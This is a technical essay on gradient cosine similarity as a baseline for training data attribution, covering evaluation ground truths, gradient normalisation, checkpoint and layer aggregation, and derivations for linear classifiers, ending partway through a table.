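# Gradient cosine similarity as a baseline for training data attribution, and when its scores are uninformative

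## What training data attribution measures and where the cosine score fits

Training data attribution (TDA) scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on a given output of that model. The output may be the probability an image classifier gives to one label, or a language model's error on one sentence. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled data, debug predictions and choose what to train on. The gradient cosine is one of the scores that take the least compute. It is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters and the direction in which the test example would push them. Researchers who propose a new attribution method often report it as a baseline.

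*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) examines a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. For one test image of a 7, many of the training images that hurt the prediction are also 7s. The paper shows one that the model treats as very different from the test image, so training on it makes the model slightly less confident that the test image is a 7.

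### Gradients, features and the cosine

A model has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Its loss $L(z;\theta)$ on an example $z=(x,y)$ measures how badly it predicts the target $y$ from the input $x$. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The per-example gradient $g(z)=\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of that loss with respect to every parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss on $z$ fastest, so a training step on $z$ moves the parameters the opposite way. The feature vector $h(x)$ contains the activations the model computes for the input, usually those entering its last layer.

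Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared scores built from both kinds of vector. For a test example $z$ and a training example $z_i$, the ones that matter here are

$$\text{Grad-Dot}=\langle g(z),g(z_i)\rangle,\qquad \text{Grad-Cos}=\frac{\langle g(z),g(z_i)\rangle}{\|g(z)\|\,\|g(z_i)\|},\qquad \text{feature cosine}=\frac{\langle h(x),h(x_i)\rangle}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x_i)\|}.$$

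The feature cosine doesn't use labels, but computing a gradient score requires a label for the test example. Hanawa and colleagues use the model's predicted label because they want to explain the prediction, whether or not it is correct. Other experiments use the true label.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the test gradient is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Four training examples then score as follows.

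| Training example | Gradient | Length | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B | (10, 0) | 10 | 30 | 0.6 |
| C | (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

B scores far higher than A under Grad-Dot because its gradient is twenty times as long. A scores higher under Grad-Cos because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient, while B's points only roughly that way. The two scores always have the same sign. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan, 2020) derives the dot product from the effect of a single training step, and calls examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. It calls an example's score with respect to itself its self-influence, and sorts training sets by self-influence to find wrong labels.

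### Three ground truths

Checking an attribution score requires measuring the effect it is supposed to predict. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without example $i$ and records how much the output changes. If the output is the test loss and it goes up, the example was helping. This takes one training run per example, and the result is noisy because two runs on identical data give different models when the initial parameters or the order of the data differ. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the target as the expected change, averaged over that randomness. Estimating this average takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 to measure the effects of just 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and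 50 models that were each missing one sequence. The average can also miss an example's effect on how much the results vary between runs. In a toy regression problem from *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), removing one data point hardly moves the mean prediction but makes the retrained models' predictions vary much more.

Often only the final model is public, so nobody outside the developer can retrain it. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training for this situation. The method continues training the final model on the full data and, separately, on the data without example $i$, then compares the two outputs. Both runs are needed because most networks have not fully converged, so the output changes with further training even when nothing is left out. Wei and colleagues average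 over 100 random data orders, which took about 1,000 GPU-hours for a BERT language model with 50 left-out examples. To a first approximation, the difference between the outputs after a little further training is proportional to Grad-Dot.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, removes large groups of examples at a time. One draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $a_i(z)$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between those sums and the outputs $f$ of the retrained models:

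$$\text{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}a_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues put the cost at 100 to 500 trained models. Removing a group gives a larger and steadier effect than removing one example, and the same retrained models serve for every method and every test example, which probably explains much of the metric's popularity.

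One weakness of LDS is that summing the scores assumes the effects of single examples roughly add up. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, explicitly makes this assumption to avoid an infeasible number of retrainings. A single very inaccurate score can also distort the sum for every subset that contains that example. Retraining noise, meanwhile, pulls the correlation towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that when results are averaged over $R$ seeds per subset, this noise shrinks the ordinary (Pearson) version of the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. Their median estimate of $\lambda$ for a small network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset is 3.43, so with the customary five seeds, a method's measured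 correlation would be only about 77% of its noise-free value. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) avoids LDS and instead deletes the top-ranked images, retrains an image generator from scratch and checks whether it can still produce the same picture.

### Contribution, sensitivity and similarity

Leave-one-out retraining and LDS concern contribution, which is how the output would have differed if an example, or a group of examples, had never been in the training set. Further training concerns sensitivity, which is how much the finished model's output would change if training continued without the example. The two are the same for a strictly convex problem, such as most logistic regressions, where training has a single best solution and reaches it. For neural networks, they can differ greatly. Wei and colleagues found that,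 on two small regression datasets, gradient-based scores that tracked further training were nearly uncorrelated with leave-one-out retraining.

The two targets are easy to confuse. Koh and Liang's stated target was retraining, but they tested their method on a convolutional network by removing a training point and continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, which is close to what Wei and colleagues now call further training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws on several such cases to argue that researchers should define the quantity they want to estimate before discussing how to approximate it.

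Attribution can also measure similarity, which needs no counterfactual. A similarity method looks for training examples that the model processes in much the same way as the test example. Hanawa and colleagues recommend Grad-Cos for this purpose. They want to be able to tell a user that the model called an image a cat because similar images in its training data were cats. Their tests fit that aim. For example, the identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class the model predicted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adopts Grad-Cos partly because it takes little compute and partly because it did best on these tests.

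None of this establishes that similar examples affected the prediction, and Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) state in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that there is no guarantee they did. Park and colleagues make the same point about inspecting the retrieved images by eye, which they consider subjective and unreliable. Similarity also depends on how it is measured. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods that draw on gradients, internal activations, external text embeddings or shared words, and found low agreement between these families. A high Grad-Cos shows that two gradients point in similar directions at one setting of the parameters. Whether it also predicts contribution or sensitivity has to be tested, and the answer can differ from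 model to model.

### What a baseline is for

Most attribution methods add further computation to a gradient comparison. Influence functions multiply one gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to account for how the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Other methods combine gradients from many checkpoints or from many separately trained models. All of this takes extra time. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test sentence to compute influence functions over the top five layers of BERT, while feature similarity took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For a test set of 1,821 sentences, that is about six days for influence functions and under a fifth of a second for feature similarity.

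A baseline shows whether a more elaborate method's extra computation improves attribution. If an influence function beats Grad-Cos against the same ground truth, the gain should come from something Grad-Cos lacks, such as the Hessian. This is why both *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) and *FrED* (2026) compare against a gradient dot product or cosine, along with a variant that takes the cosine at several checkpoints. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods for language models on data selection, toxicity filtering and tracing facts to their sources. No method did best on every task, and there were trade-offs between the elaborate methods and simpler baselines.

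However, the Grad-Cos baseline must be able to rank the training examples before beating it can show that a method's machinery works. When Grad-Cos gives every example the same score, beating it is no more informative than beating random scores.

### Four ways for a score to be uninformative

Let $a_i(z)$ be the score of training example $i$ on test example $z$. The score is constant if, for a given $z$, it is the same for every $i$. A constant score doesn't rank the training examples, and its LDS is undefined. The subsets all have the same size, so their summed scores are equal, and computing a correlation with a constant requires dividing by zero. Software may still return a number. The estimator of Vary and colleagues returns 0, which in a results table looks the same as the LDS of a ranking that failed.

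A group-only score differs between groups of training examples, such as classes or answer formats, but not within them. Koh and Liang's digit example comes close to this. Dropping the Hessian from their influence function leaves Grad-Dot, up to a sign convention. Because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 is then scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. The size of the score still varies between images, but its sign depends only on the label and so can't identify the harmful 7s. In language models the group can be less obvious. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that gradient similarity depends more on the format of the answer than on the content of the task. A group-only score can do very well on a test based only on groups. A score of 1 for training examples in the predicted class and 0 for all others would always pass the identical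 class test, while random scores pass it with probability $1/C$ for $C$ balanced classes, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes.

Scores can vary across training examples yet rank them the same way for every test example. This happens, for example, when $a_i(z)=u(z)\,s_i$ with $u(z)$ positive, so that the test example only rescales a fixed list. Hanawa and colleagues found nearly this pattern with Grad-Dot on CIFAR-10, where a handful of training images with extremely long gradients ranked highest for many different test images, whatever their class. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found it with influence functions on text, where examples with high loss dominated. Such a list may be useful for finding odd or mislabelled data, but it does not explain any particular prediction. Detecting the problem requires comparing rankings across test examples. Dividing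 by gradient length prevents long gradients from causing it.

Finally, a score can be mostly noise. The training examples get different scores, but the differences depend mainly on the random seed, the choice of checkpoint or a random compression of the gradients, so they would change in another run. Vary and colleagues measure this noise as the variance of the random part of a method's predictions divided by the variance of the part that persists across runs. Averaging the scores from $E$ independent runs divides the random part's variance by $E$, so more computation can help with a noisy score but not with a constant one.

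## What dividing by gradient length keeps and discards

The gradient dot product estimates how much a small training step on one example would change the loss on the test example. For a single test example, using cosine similarity instead changes the ranking only by removing the effect of the training gradient's length. Whether that improves the ranking depends on why some gradients are longer than others and on what the scores are supposed to predict.

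### From one training step to the dot product

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest of the usual training algorithms, moves the parameters a short way against the gradient. A step on training example $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives new parameters $\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g(z_i)$. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the loss on the test example $z$:

$$L(z;\theta')\approx L(z;\theta)+\langle g(z),\theta'-\theta\rangle=L(z;\theta)-\eta\,\langle g(z),g(z_i)\rangle.$$

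The test loss therefore falls by about $\eta$ times Grad-Dot. This omits terms of order $\eta^2$, which are small when the step is small. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 over many training steps and 100 test images. If each step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each example's predicted contribution is divided by $b$, which doesn't change the ranking.

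### Three ways to set the size of the step

In this derivation, every example gets the same learning rate, so an example with a longer gradient moves the parameters further. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, instead fix how much the step changes the network's output on the example itself. For a network with a single output $f(x)$, the parameter change

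$$\delta\theta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x_i)}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2}$$

raises the output on $x_i$ by $\varepsilon$, to first order. It also changes the output on any other input $x$ by about $\varepsilon\,k(x_i,x)$, where

$$k(x_i,x)=\frac{\langle\nabla_\theta f(x_i),\nabla_\theta f(x)\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2}.$$

If $k$ is large, the network can hardly change its output on one input without changing it on the other, so Charpiat and colleagues use $k$ as their measure of similarity. The measure is asymmetric. If the gradient at $x_i$ is twice as long as the gradient at $x$, $k(x_i,x)$ is a quarter of $k(x,x_i)$. Two natural changes make it symmetric. Dropping the denominator gives the dot product, and replacing it with the product of the two gradient lengths gives the cosine, which has the advantage of a fixed range.

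*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* makes the same argument for losses instead of outputs. A parameter change that lowers the loss on $z_i$ by $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss on $z$ by about $\varepsilon\langle g(z),g(z_i)\rangle/\|g(z_i)\|^2$.

The cosine also corresponds to a training step that moves the parameters the same distance for every example. Moving them a distance $\delta$ against $g(z_i)$ lowers the test loss by about $\delta\,\|g(z)\|$ times Grad-Cos. The table applies all three rules to the four training examples from the previous section, with test gradient $(3,4)$ and $\eta$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ all set to 0.01. The entries are predicted decreases in test loss, so a negative entry is a predicted increase.

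| Same for every example | A (length 0.5) | B (length 10) | C (length 5) | D (length 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (dot product) | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.018 |
| Distance moved (cosine) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Fall in training loss (asymmetric kernel) | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0 | −0.05 |

The length of the training gradient multiplies the score in the first row, has no effect in the second and divides the score in the third. B is by far the most helpful example at a fixed learning rate, but helps very little when every example's own loss must fall by the same amount. Ranking training examples by the asymmetric kernel would therefore favour short gradients as strongly as the dot product favours long ones.

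The length of the test gradient multiplies every entry in the table, so it can't change the ranking for a given test example. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) leaves it out of its normalised influence functions for this reason. The test gradient's length doesn't affect the LDS either, because the LDS ranks the subsets separately for each test example. But it does matter when combining gradients from several test examples. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), which studies models that generate music, looks for the direction shared by the gradients of many generated outputs. It divides each gradient by its length before averaging so that the longest ones don't dominate the mean.

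### Gradients of the output and gradients of the loss

Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the network's output, which require no label. Most attribution work uses gradients of the loss. For a network with one output, the two differ only by a factor: $g(z)=r(z)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$, where $r(z)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For logistic loss this derivative is the residual, the prediction minus the target, and for squared error it is proportional to the residual. Substituting gives

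$$\text{Grad-Dot}=r(z)\,r(z_i)\,\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\rangle,$$

$$\text{Grad-Cos}=\operatorname{sign}\big(r(z)\,r(z_i)\big)\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta f(x),\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\big).$$

The dot product is larger for examples on which the model makes larger errors, while the cosine keeps only the sign of each error. If a model that predicts house prices overvalues one of two nearly identical houses and undervalues the other, their output gradients have a cosine near 1, but their loss gradients have a cosine near −1. The negative sign is useful because correcting the first error would make the second one worse. Charpiat and colleagues observed that the cosine of output gradients is very rarely negative, so most negative scores in this setting come from errors in opposite directions.

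The size of the model's error, which the division discards, can matter too. Suppose the model values two identical houses at 300,000, and one sold for 299,000 and the other for 200,000. Their loss gradients have a cosine of exactly 1, even though the model was off by 1,000 on one house and 100,000 on the other.

With several outputs, the loss gradient is the sum of the individual outputs' gradients, each multiplied by its entry in the residual. The residual therefore affects the gradient's direction as well as its length, so dividing by length can't remove it. Charpiat and colleagues avoid residuals by computing a $d\times d$ matrix of inner products between the gradients of the $d$ outputs, normalising it, and averaging its diagonal into a single number. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LESS*, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, that this is impractical for language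 models. There would be an output for each of roughly 32,000 vocabulary tokens, and every partial text would count as a separate input, whereas a loss gradient takes a single backward pass per example.

### The argument for normalising

Under the dot product, a training example can rank high simply because its gradient is long. Hanawa and colleagues give a condition for this. The dot product of the test gradient with $g(z_i)$ is never more than the product of their lengths, so another training example $z_j$ outranks $z_i$ whenever

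$$\|g(z_i)\|<\|g(z_j)\|\cos\big(g(z),g(z_j)\big).$$

This holds no matter how well $z_i$ is aligned with the test example. In the table, any example with a gradient of B's length would outrank A if its cosine with the test gradient exceeded 0.05, even though A's cosine is 1. A few images dominated the Grad-Dot rankings on CIFAR-10 for this reason.

Gradients are often long because the loss is high. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for models with one output, an example with a lower loss also has a derivative of the loss with respect to the output that is smaller in magnitude, provided the loss is strictly convex and either symmetric around zero or always decreasing. The result covers logistic and squared loss, but it concerns only the factor $r(z)$, and the rest of the gradient can still vary in length. As a consequence, gradient-based methods treat confidently predicted training examples as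 unimportant, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call a low-loss penalty.

Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 MNIST images of the digit 0, labelled as airplanes, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the digits misclassified MNIST test images about half the time, close to chance. Networks trained with them always classified a test 0 as an airplane, so those 150 images determined the prediction. Yet none of the standard methods tested, including influence functions and two variants of the gradient dot product, consistently ranked the digits among the five most influential training images. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. The digits had a median loss often several orders of magnitude below that of the other images, and correspondingly short gradients. When Hammoudeh and Lowd scaled each gradient to length 1, the top five images were consistently digits.

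Digits look nothing like frogs or airplanes, so almost any similarity measure should find them. The same researchers ran a second experiment without planted images, which is better evidence. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they removed the top-ranked training images for one test image, retrained 20 models and counted how often the retrained models misclassified that image. Normalised versions of influence functions and of the gradient dot product did at least as well as the originals at every fraction removed.

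Another remedy is to filter the results. When listing influential examples for text and image classifiers, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues dropped misclassified training examples, because their long gradients ranked them near the top for many test examples. Filtering makes the lists easier to read, but it can remove a mislabelled example that caused an error.

### The theoretical objection

Wei and colleagues object that the first-order theory leads to the dot product and gives no reason to divide by length. Their derivation starts from further training, where the parameters $\theta$ of the finished model change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. They replace the summed training loss $R$ with its first-order expansion and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ to keep the change small. Minimising the result gives

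$$\Delta\theta_{\text{all}}=-\tfrac1\lambda\nabla_\theta R,\qquad \Delta\theta_{-i}=-\tfrac1\lambda\big(\nabla_\theta R-g(z_i)\big)$$

for training on all the data and on the data without example $i$. The difference between the two is $g(z_i)/\lambda$. Multiplying it by the test gradient gives the predicted effect of leaving the example out, which is Grad-Dot divided by $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking. The length of $g(z_i)$ does, because leaving out an example with a long gradient changes the update more. In their experiments, too, Grad-Dot generally predicted further training better than Grad-Cos.

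The fixed-distance step described above yields the cosine, but in ordinary training SGD uses the same learning rate for every example, so the step length varies with the length of the gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd also accept that large gradients have large effects on a model, but they object that the usual approximations depend on almost nothing else.

The objection seems right if the target is sensitivity, because a little more training on an example that the model already fits will change little. It is weaker if the target is contribution. The 150 digits had short gradients because training on them had succeeded, and each digit's loss was low partly because the other 149 were also in the training set. A dot product computed at the end of training mostly reflects what the model has yet to learn. The cosine doesn't rank these examples lower for having short gradients, but it can't recover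 how much each one contributed. An example that changed the model a great deal in the first epoch can have the same final cosine as one that never changed it much.

A practical response is to measure gradient length and direction separately. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* correlates each training example's overall score with its gradient length and, separately, with its cosine to the common direction of the outputs. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tries to trace a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning to individual training episodes. It uses the dot product, the cosine, and a control that ranks episodes by gradient length alone, ignoring the behaviour. If the control does about as well as the other scores, their apparent success reflects gradient length.

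### Choosing the test label and the layers

When a model misclassifies the test example, the scores depend on whether the example's gradient uses the true label or the predicted one. Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted label, as do Hammoudeh and Lowd, who look for planted training data that caused the error. Training examples that pushed the model towards its wrong answer then get positive scores, whereas they would tend to get negative scores with the true label.

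For a binary classifier with one output, switching the test example's label exactly reverses the ranking. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of the positive class. The residual is $p-1$ if the label is positive and $p$ if it is negative, so switching the label flips the sign of the test gradient and of every cosine. With more classes, the reversal is generally not exact, but Grad-Cos results for misclassified test examples are still not comparable if they use different labels.

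The second choice is which parameters to include. Using only the last layer saves time and memory, and Pruthi, Liu and colleagues did this for their image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a poorly chosen subset can leave out the relevant part of the model. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* reports an early bug in which the code kept only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered about 43 rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors, none of them for the tokens that triggered the behaviour under study.

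Including every layer doesn't give each layer an equal say. The cosine over the full gradient is a weighted sum of the cosines within single layers:

$$\text{Grad-Cos}=\sum_l w_l\cos\big(g_l(z),g_l(z_i)\big),\qquad w_l=\frac{\|g_l(z)\|}{\|g(z)\|}\cdot\frac{\|g_l(z_i)\|}{\|g(z_i)\|}.$$

Here $g_l$ is the part of the gradient for layer $l$. Layers with long gradients dominate the sum. In a network that Hammoudeh and Lowd attacked in two ways, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient length of the attacked test images. Dividing by the overall length does not change this imbalance.

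### Combining checkpoints

A model's gradients change during training, so a score from the final checkpoint reflects only the end of the process. TracIn, the method of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, adds up the first-order effects of all the steps in which the model trained on $z_i$. Storing the parameters at every step is impractical, so the version in common use, TracInCP, takes a few saved checkpoints $\theta_t$ and computes

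$$\text{TracInCP}(z_i,z)=\sum_t\eta_t\,\langle g_t(z),g_t(z_i)\rangle,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ the learning rate around that time. Every training example gets a score at every checkpoint, whether or not it was in a recent batch. This also removes an oddity of the step-by-step version, which can give two identical training examples very different scores because they happened to be in different batches.

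The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. In the MNIST experiments of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than one from the end, when the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. On CIFAR-10, an earlier checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one found more mislabelled trucks. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave much the same results as weighting them by learning rate.

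Hammoudeh and Lowd replace the dot product at each checkpoint with a cosine, and call the result gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\text{GAS}(z_i,z)=\sum_t\eta_t\,\cos\big(g_t(z),g_t(z_i)\big).$$

With several checkpoints, the length of the test gradient can change the ranking because it varies across the terms of the sum. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that it tends to be greatest early in training and at checkpoints where the model's prediction differs from its final one. TracInCP gives these checkpoints more weight. GAS weights all checkpoints equally apart from the learning rate, however large or small their gradients are. This prevents a single checkpoint from dominating, but it also lets late checkpoints, where little is still changing, contribute a large part of the score.

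### Normalising before or after the sum

To get a cosine over several layers or checkpoints, one can either normalise each part and then add, or add the dot products and then normalise. The two methods can rank the same examples differently. Suppose there are two parts, either two layers or two checkpoints with equal learning rates, and two training examples. The test gradient and both training gradients have length 10 in the first part and length 1 in the second.

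| Training example | Cosine, part 1 | Cosine, part 2 | Sum of dot products | Normalised after adding | Average of the two cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.5 | 1 | 51 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

E ranks first if the division comes last, because the first part then has a hundred times the weight of the second. Normalising each part first gives the two parts equal weight, and F then ranks first by a wide margin.

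For layers, *Select or Project?* (2026) normalises after adding. It stores the dot products for each component of a language model and can then compute the cosine over any set $S$ of components without computing the gradients again:

$$\cos_S(z,z_i)=\frac{\sum_{l\in S}\langle g_l(z),g_l(z_i)\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_{l\in S}\|g_l(z)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{l\in S}\|g_l(z_i)\|^2}}.$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a layerwise form of GAS, which normalises within each layer before adding. It did best in their removal experiment, except when they removed a large share of the training data, when ordinary GAS did slightly better. Ordinary GAS normalises after adding over layers but before adding over checkpoints. The label "gradient cosine" alone in a results table could therefore refer to any of several scores.

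### Adam steps and averages over tokens

The derivation of the dot product assumes SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, $m$, and another of their squares, $v$, and moves each parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Xia and colleagues therefore replace the training gradient in LESS with the step $\Gamma(z_i)$ that Adam would take on $z_i$:

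$$\text{LESS}(z_i,z)=\sum_t\bar\eta_t\,\cos\big(g_t(z),\Gamma_t(z_i)\big),$$

where $\bar\eta_t$ is the average learning rate in epoch $t$. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses these scores as one of several measures of similarity between candidate training data and a target task.

LESS scores data before the main training run, so Xia and colleagues first train briefly on a random 5% of the data to obtain the checkpoints and Adam's running averages. They train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. For Llama-2-7B, the adapter gradients have less than 2% as many entries as gradients for the full model, and random projection compresses them further. Xia and colleagues average the gradients of a few test examples from each subtask before normalising, so an example with a longer gradient has more effect on the average direction.

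LESS compares two different kinds of vector, so an example's score with itself is generally below 1. The Adam step also includes past gradients from other examples. With the usual setting, $m$ is 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the new gradient. The previous value is the same for every candidate at a given checkpoint, which tends to make their scores more alike. Using Adam steps improved results modestly. When Xia and colleagues selected the best 5% of the data for fine-tuning, the Adam version averaged 50.5 points over three benchmarks and the SGD version averaged 49.7. SGD was slightly ahead on one of the three.

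Normalisation made a larger difference, for a reason specific to text. The loss on an answer is an average over its tokens, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. Xia and colleagues found that longer answers have shorter gradients, and they suggest a simple model in which every token gradient is a shared direction plus independent noise. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves a shorter gradient. Under this model, the dot product has the same expected value for answers of any length, but it varies more for short answers, so more of them reach the top of the ranking by chance. The cosine counteracts this by dividing by the gradient's length, which the noise increases. Xia and colleagues caution that tokens in the same text are related, so the noise is unlikely to be independent.

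They compared the two scores by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the top 5% of the data by each score. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TydiQA (questions in many languages) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). Brackets show the average length of the selected answers in tokens.

| Benchmark | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
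| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product favored very short answers for all three benchmarks and did worse than random selection on two of them. Selecting by cosine also favored short answers for MMLU, but the correct answers there are single letters, so short training answers may suit the task. For BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning, the cosine's selections were about as long as random ones. Xia and colleagues see the preference for short answers as a reason to select individual tokens, not as a failure of the first-order theory, because some tokens in an answer help with the target task and others don't. They thought selecting tokens required too much computation for large models at the time.

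## When the score is exactly constant or undefined

Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a classifier with a single linear layer, Grad-Cos is the product of two cosines, one between the model's errors on the two examples and one between their features. In some common models, one of these cosines is constant or nearly constant, so Grad-Cos ranks the training examples by the other alone. Results marked "(derivation)" follow from this product, or from the definition of the cosine, in a few lines of algebra and do not come from a published source.

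### Errors times features

Suppose the last layer multiplies the feature vector $h$ by a weight matrix with one row $w_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting numbers (the logits) into probabilities $p_c$. In logistic regression, the features are simply the inputs. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Its derivative with respect to one row of weights is

$$\nabla_{w_c}L=r_c\,h,\qquad r=p-e_y,$$

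where $e_y$ is 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The residual $r$ is now a vector with one entry per class. Every row of the gradient is the same feature vector, multiplied by that class's entry in the residual. Adding up the rows gives the dot product of two gradients:

$$\langle g(z),g(z_i)\rangle=\sum_c r_c(z)\,r_c(z_i)\,\langle h(x),h(x_i)\rangle=\langle r(z),r(z_i)\rangle\,\langle h(x),h(x_i)\rangle.$$

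The same formula with $z_i=z$ shows that the length of a gradient is $\|r\|\,\|h\|$. Dividing by both lengths leaves

$$\text{Grad-Cos}=\cos\big(r(z),r(z_i)\big)\,\cos\big(h(x),h(x_i)\big).$$

A residual is negative at the correct label and positive or zero at every other label. As Hanawa and colleagues point out, the residual cosine is therefore never negative for two examples with the same label but can be negative for two examples with different labels.

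A tighter bound is possible (derivation). Let $q$ be the probabilities of the wrong classes, rescaled to sum to 1, with a zero at the correct label. Then $r$ is a positive multiple of $q-e_y$. For two examples with the same label,

$$\cos(r,r_i)=\frac{1+\langle q,q_i\rangle}{\sqrt{(1+\|q\|^2)(1+\|q_i\|^2)}}.$$

When the labels match, the numerator is at least 1 and the denominator at most 2, so the residual cosine is at least ½. When they differ, the numerator is at most $\|q\|\,\|q_i\|$, so the cosine is at most ½. The residual factor alone therefore never ranks an example from another class above one that shares the test example's label, however badly the model fits. The two groups can tie at ½, for instance if the model gives a cat image probability ½ for "cat" and ½ for "fox", and a dog image ½ for "dog" and ½ for "fox".

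### Two classes, or one output

With two classes the probabilities add up to 1, so the residual is always a multiple of $(1,-1)$. The multiplier is negative if the first class is correct and positive if the second is. The residual cosine is then exactly +1 for two examples with the same label and exactly −1 otherwise, and for the last layer

$$\text{Grad-Cos}=\pm\cos\big(h(x),h(x_i)\big)\qquad\text{(derivation)}.$$

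For a binary classifier, last-layer Grad-Cos ranks training examples that share the test example's label in the same order as feature cosine, and ranks the rest in the reverse order. A results table may list the two as separate baselines, but they differ only in that Grad-Cos uses the labels to set the sign of the score. If Grad-Cos performs better, the whole gain comes from that sign.

This explains a result that Hanawa and colleagues report but do not derive. Their identical subclass test randomly merges a dataset's original classes into two new ones, trains a model on those, and checks whether the top-ranked training example comes from the same original class as the test example. The residual cosine alone did about as well as chance. With two classes it could do no better, because it equals 1 for every training example in the same merged class as the test example. They conclude that Grad-Cos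 needs the whole gradient to work on this test. For logistic regression, the rest of the gradient is the input.

For a model with one output trained on squared error, the gradient of the output with respect to the last layer's weights is the feature vector, so Grad-Cos is again plus or minus the feature cosine. The sign depends on the predictions as well as the labels, as in the earlier house price example. When a model fits its training data almost exactly, the last few training steps can determine many of these signs.

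### One parameter, parallel features and biases

With only one parameter, each gradient is a single number, and the cosine of two non-zero numbers is 1 if their signs agree and −1 if they don't (derivation). For example, a logistic regression with one weight, $w=1$, no bias, and labels $y=\pm1$ has the loss $\log(1+e^{-ywx})$, whose derivative with respect to $w$ is $-yx/(1+e^{ywx})$. For the test point $x=2$, $y=+1$, the derivative is −0.238.

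| Training point $(x,y)$ | Gradient | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|
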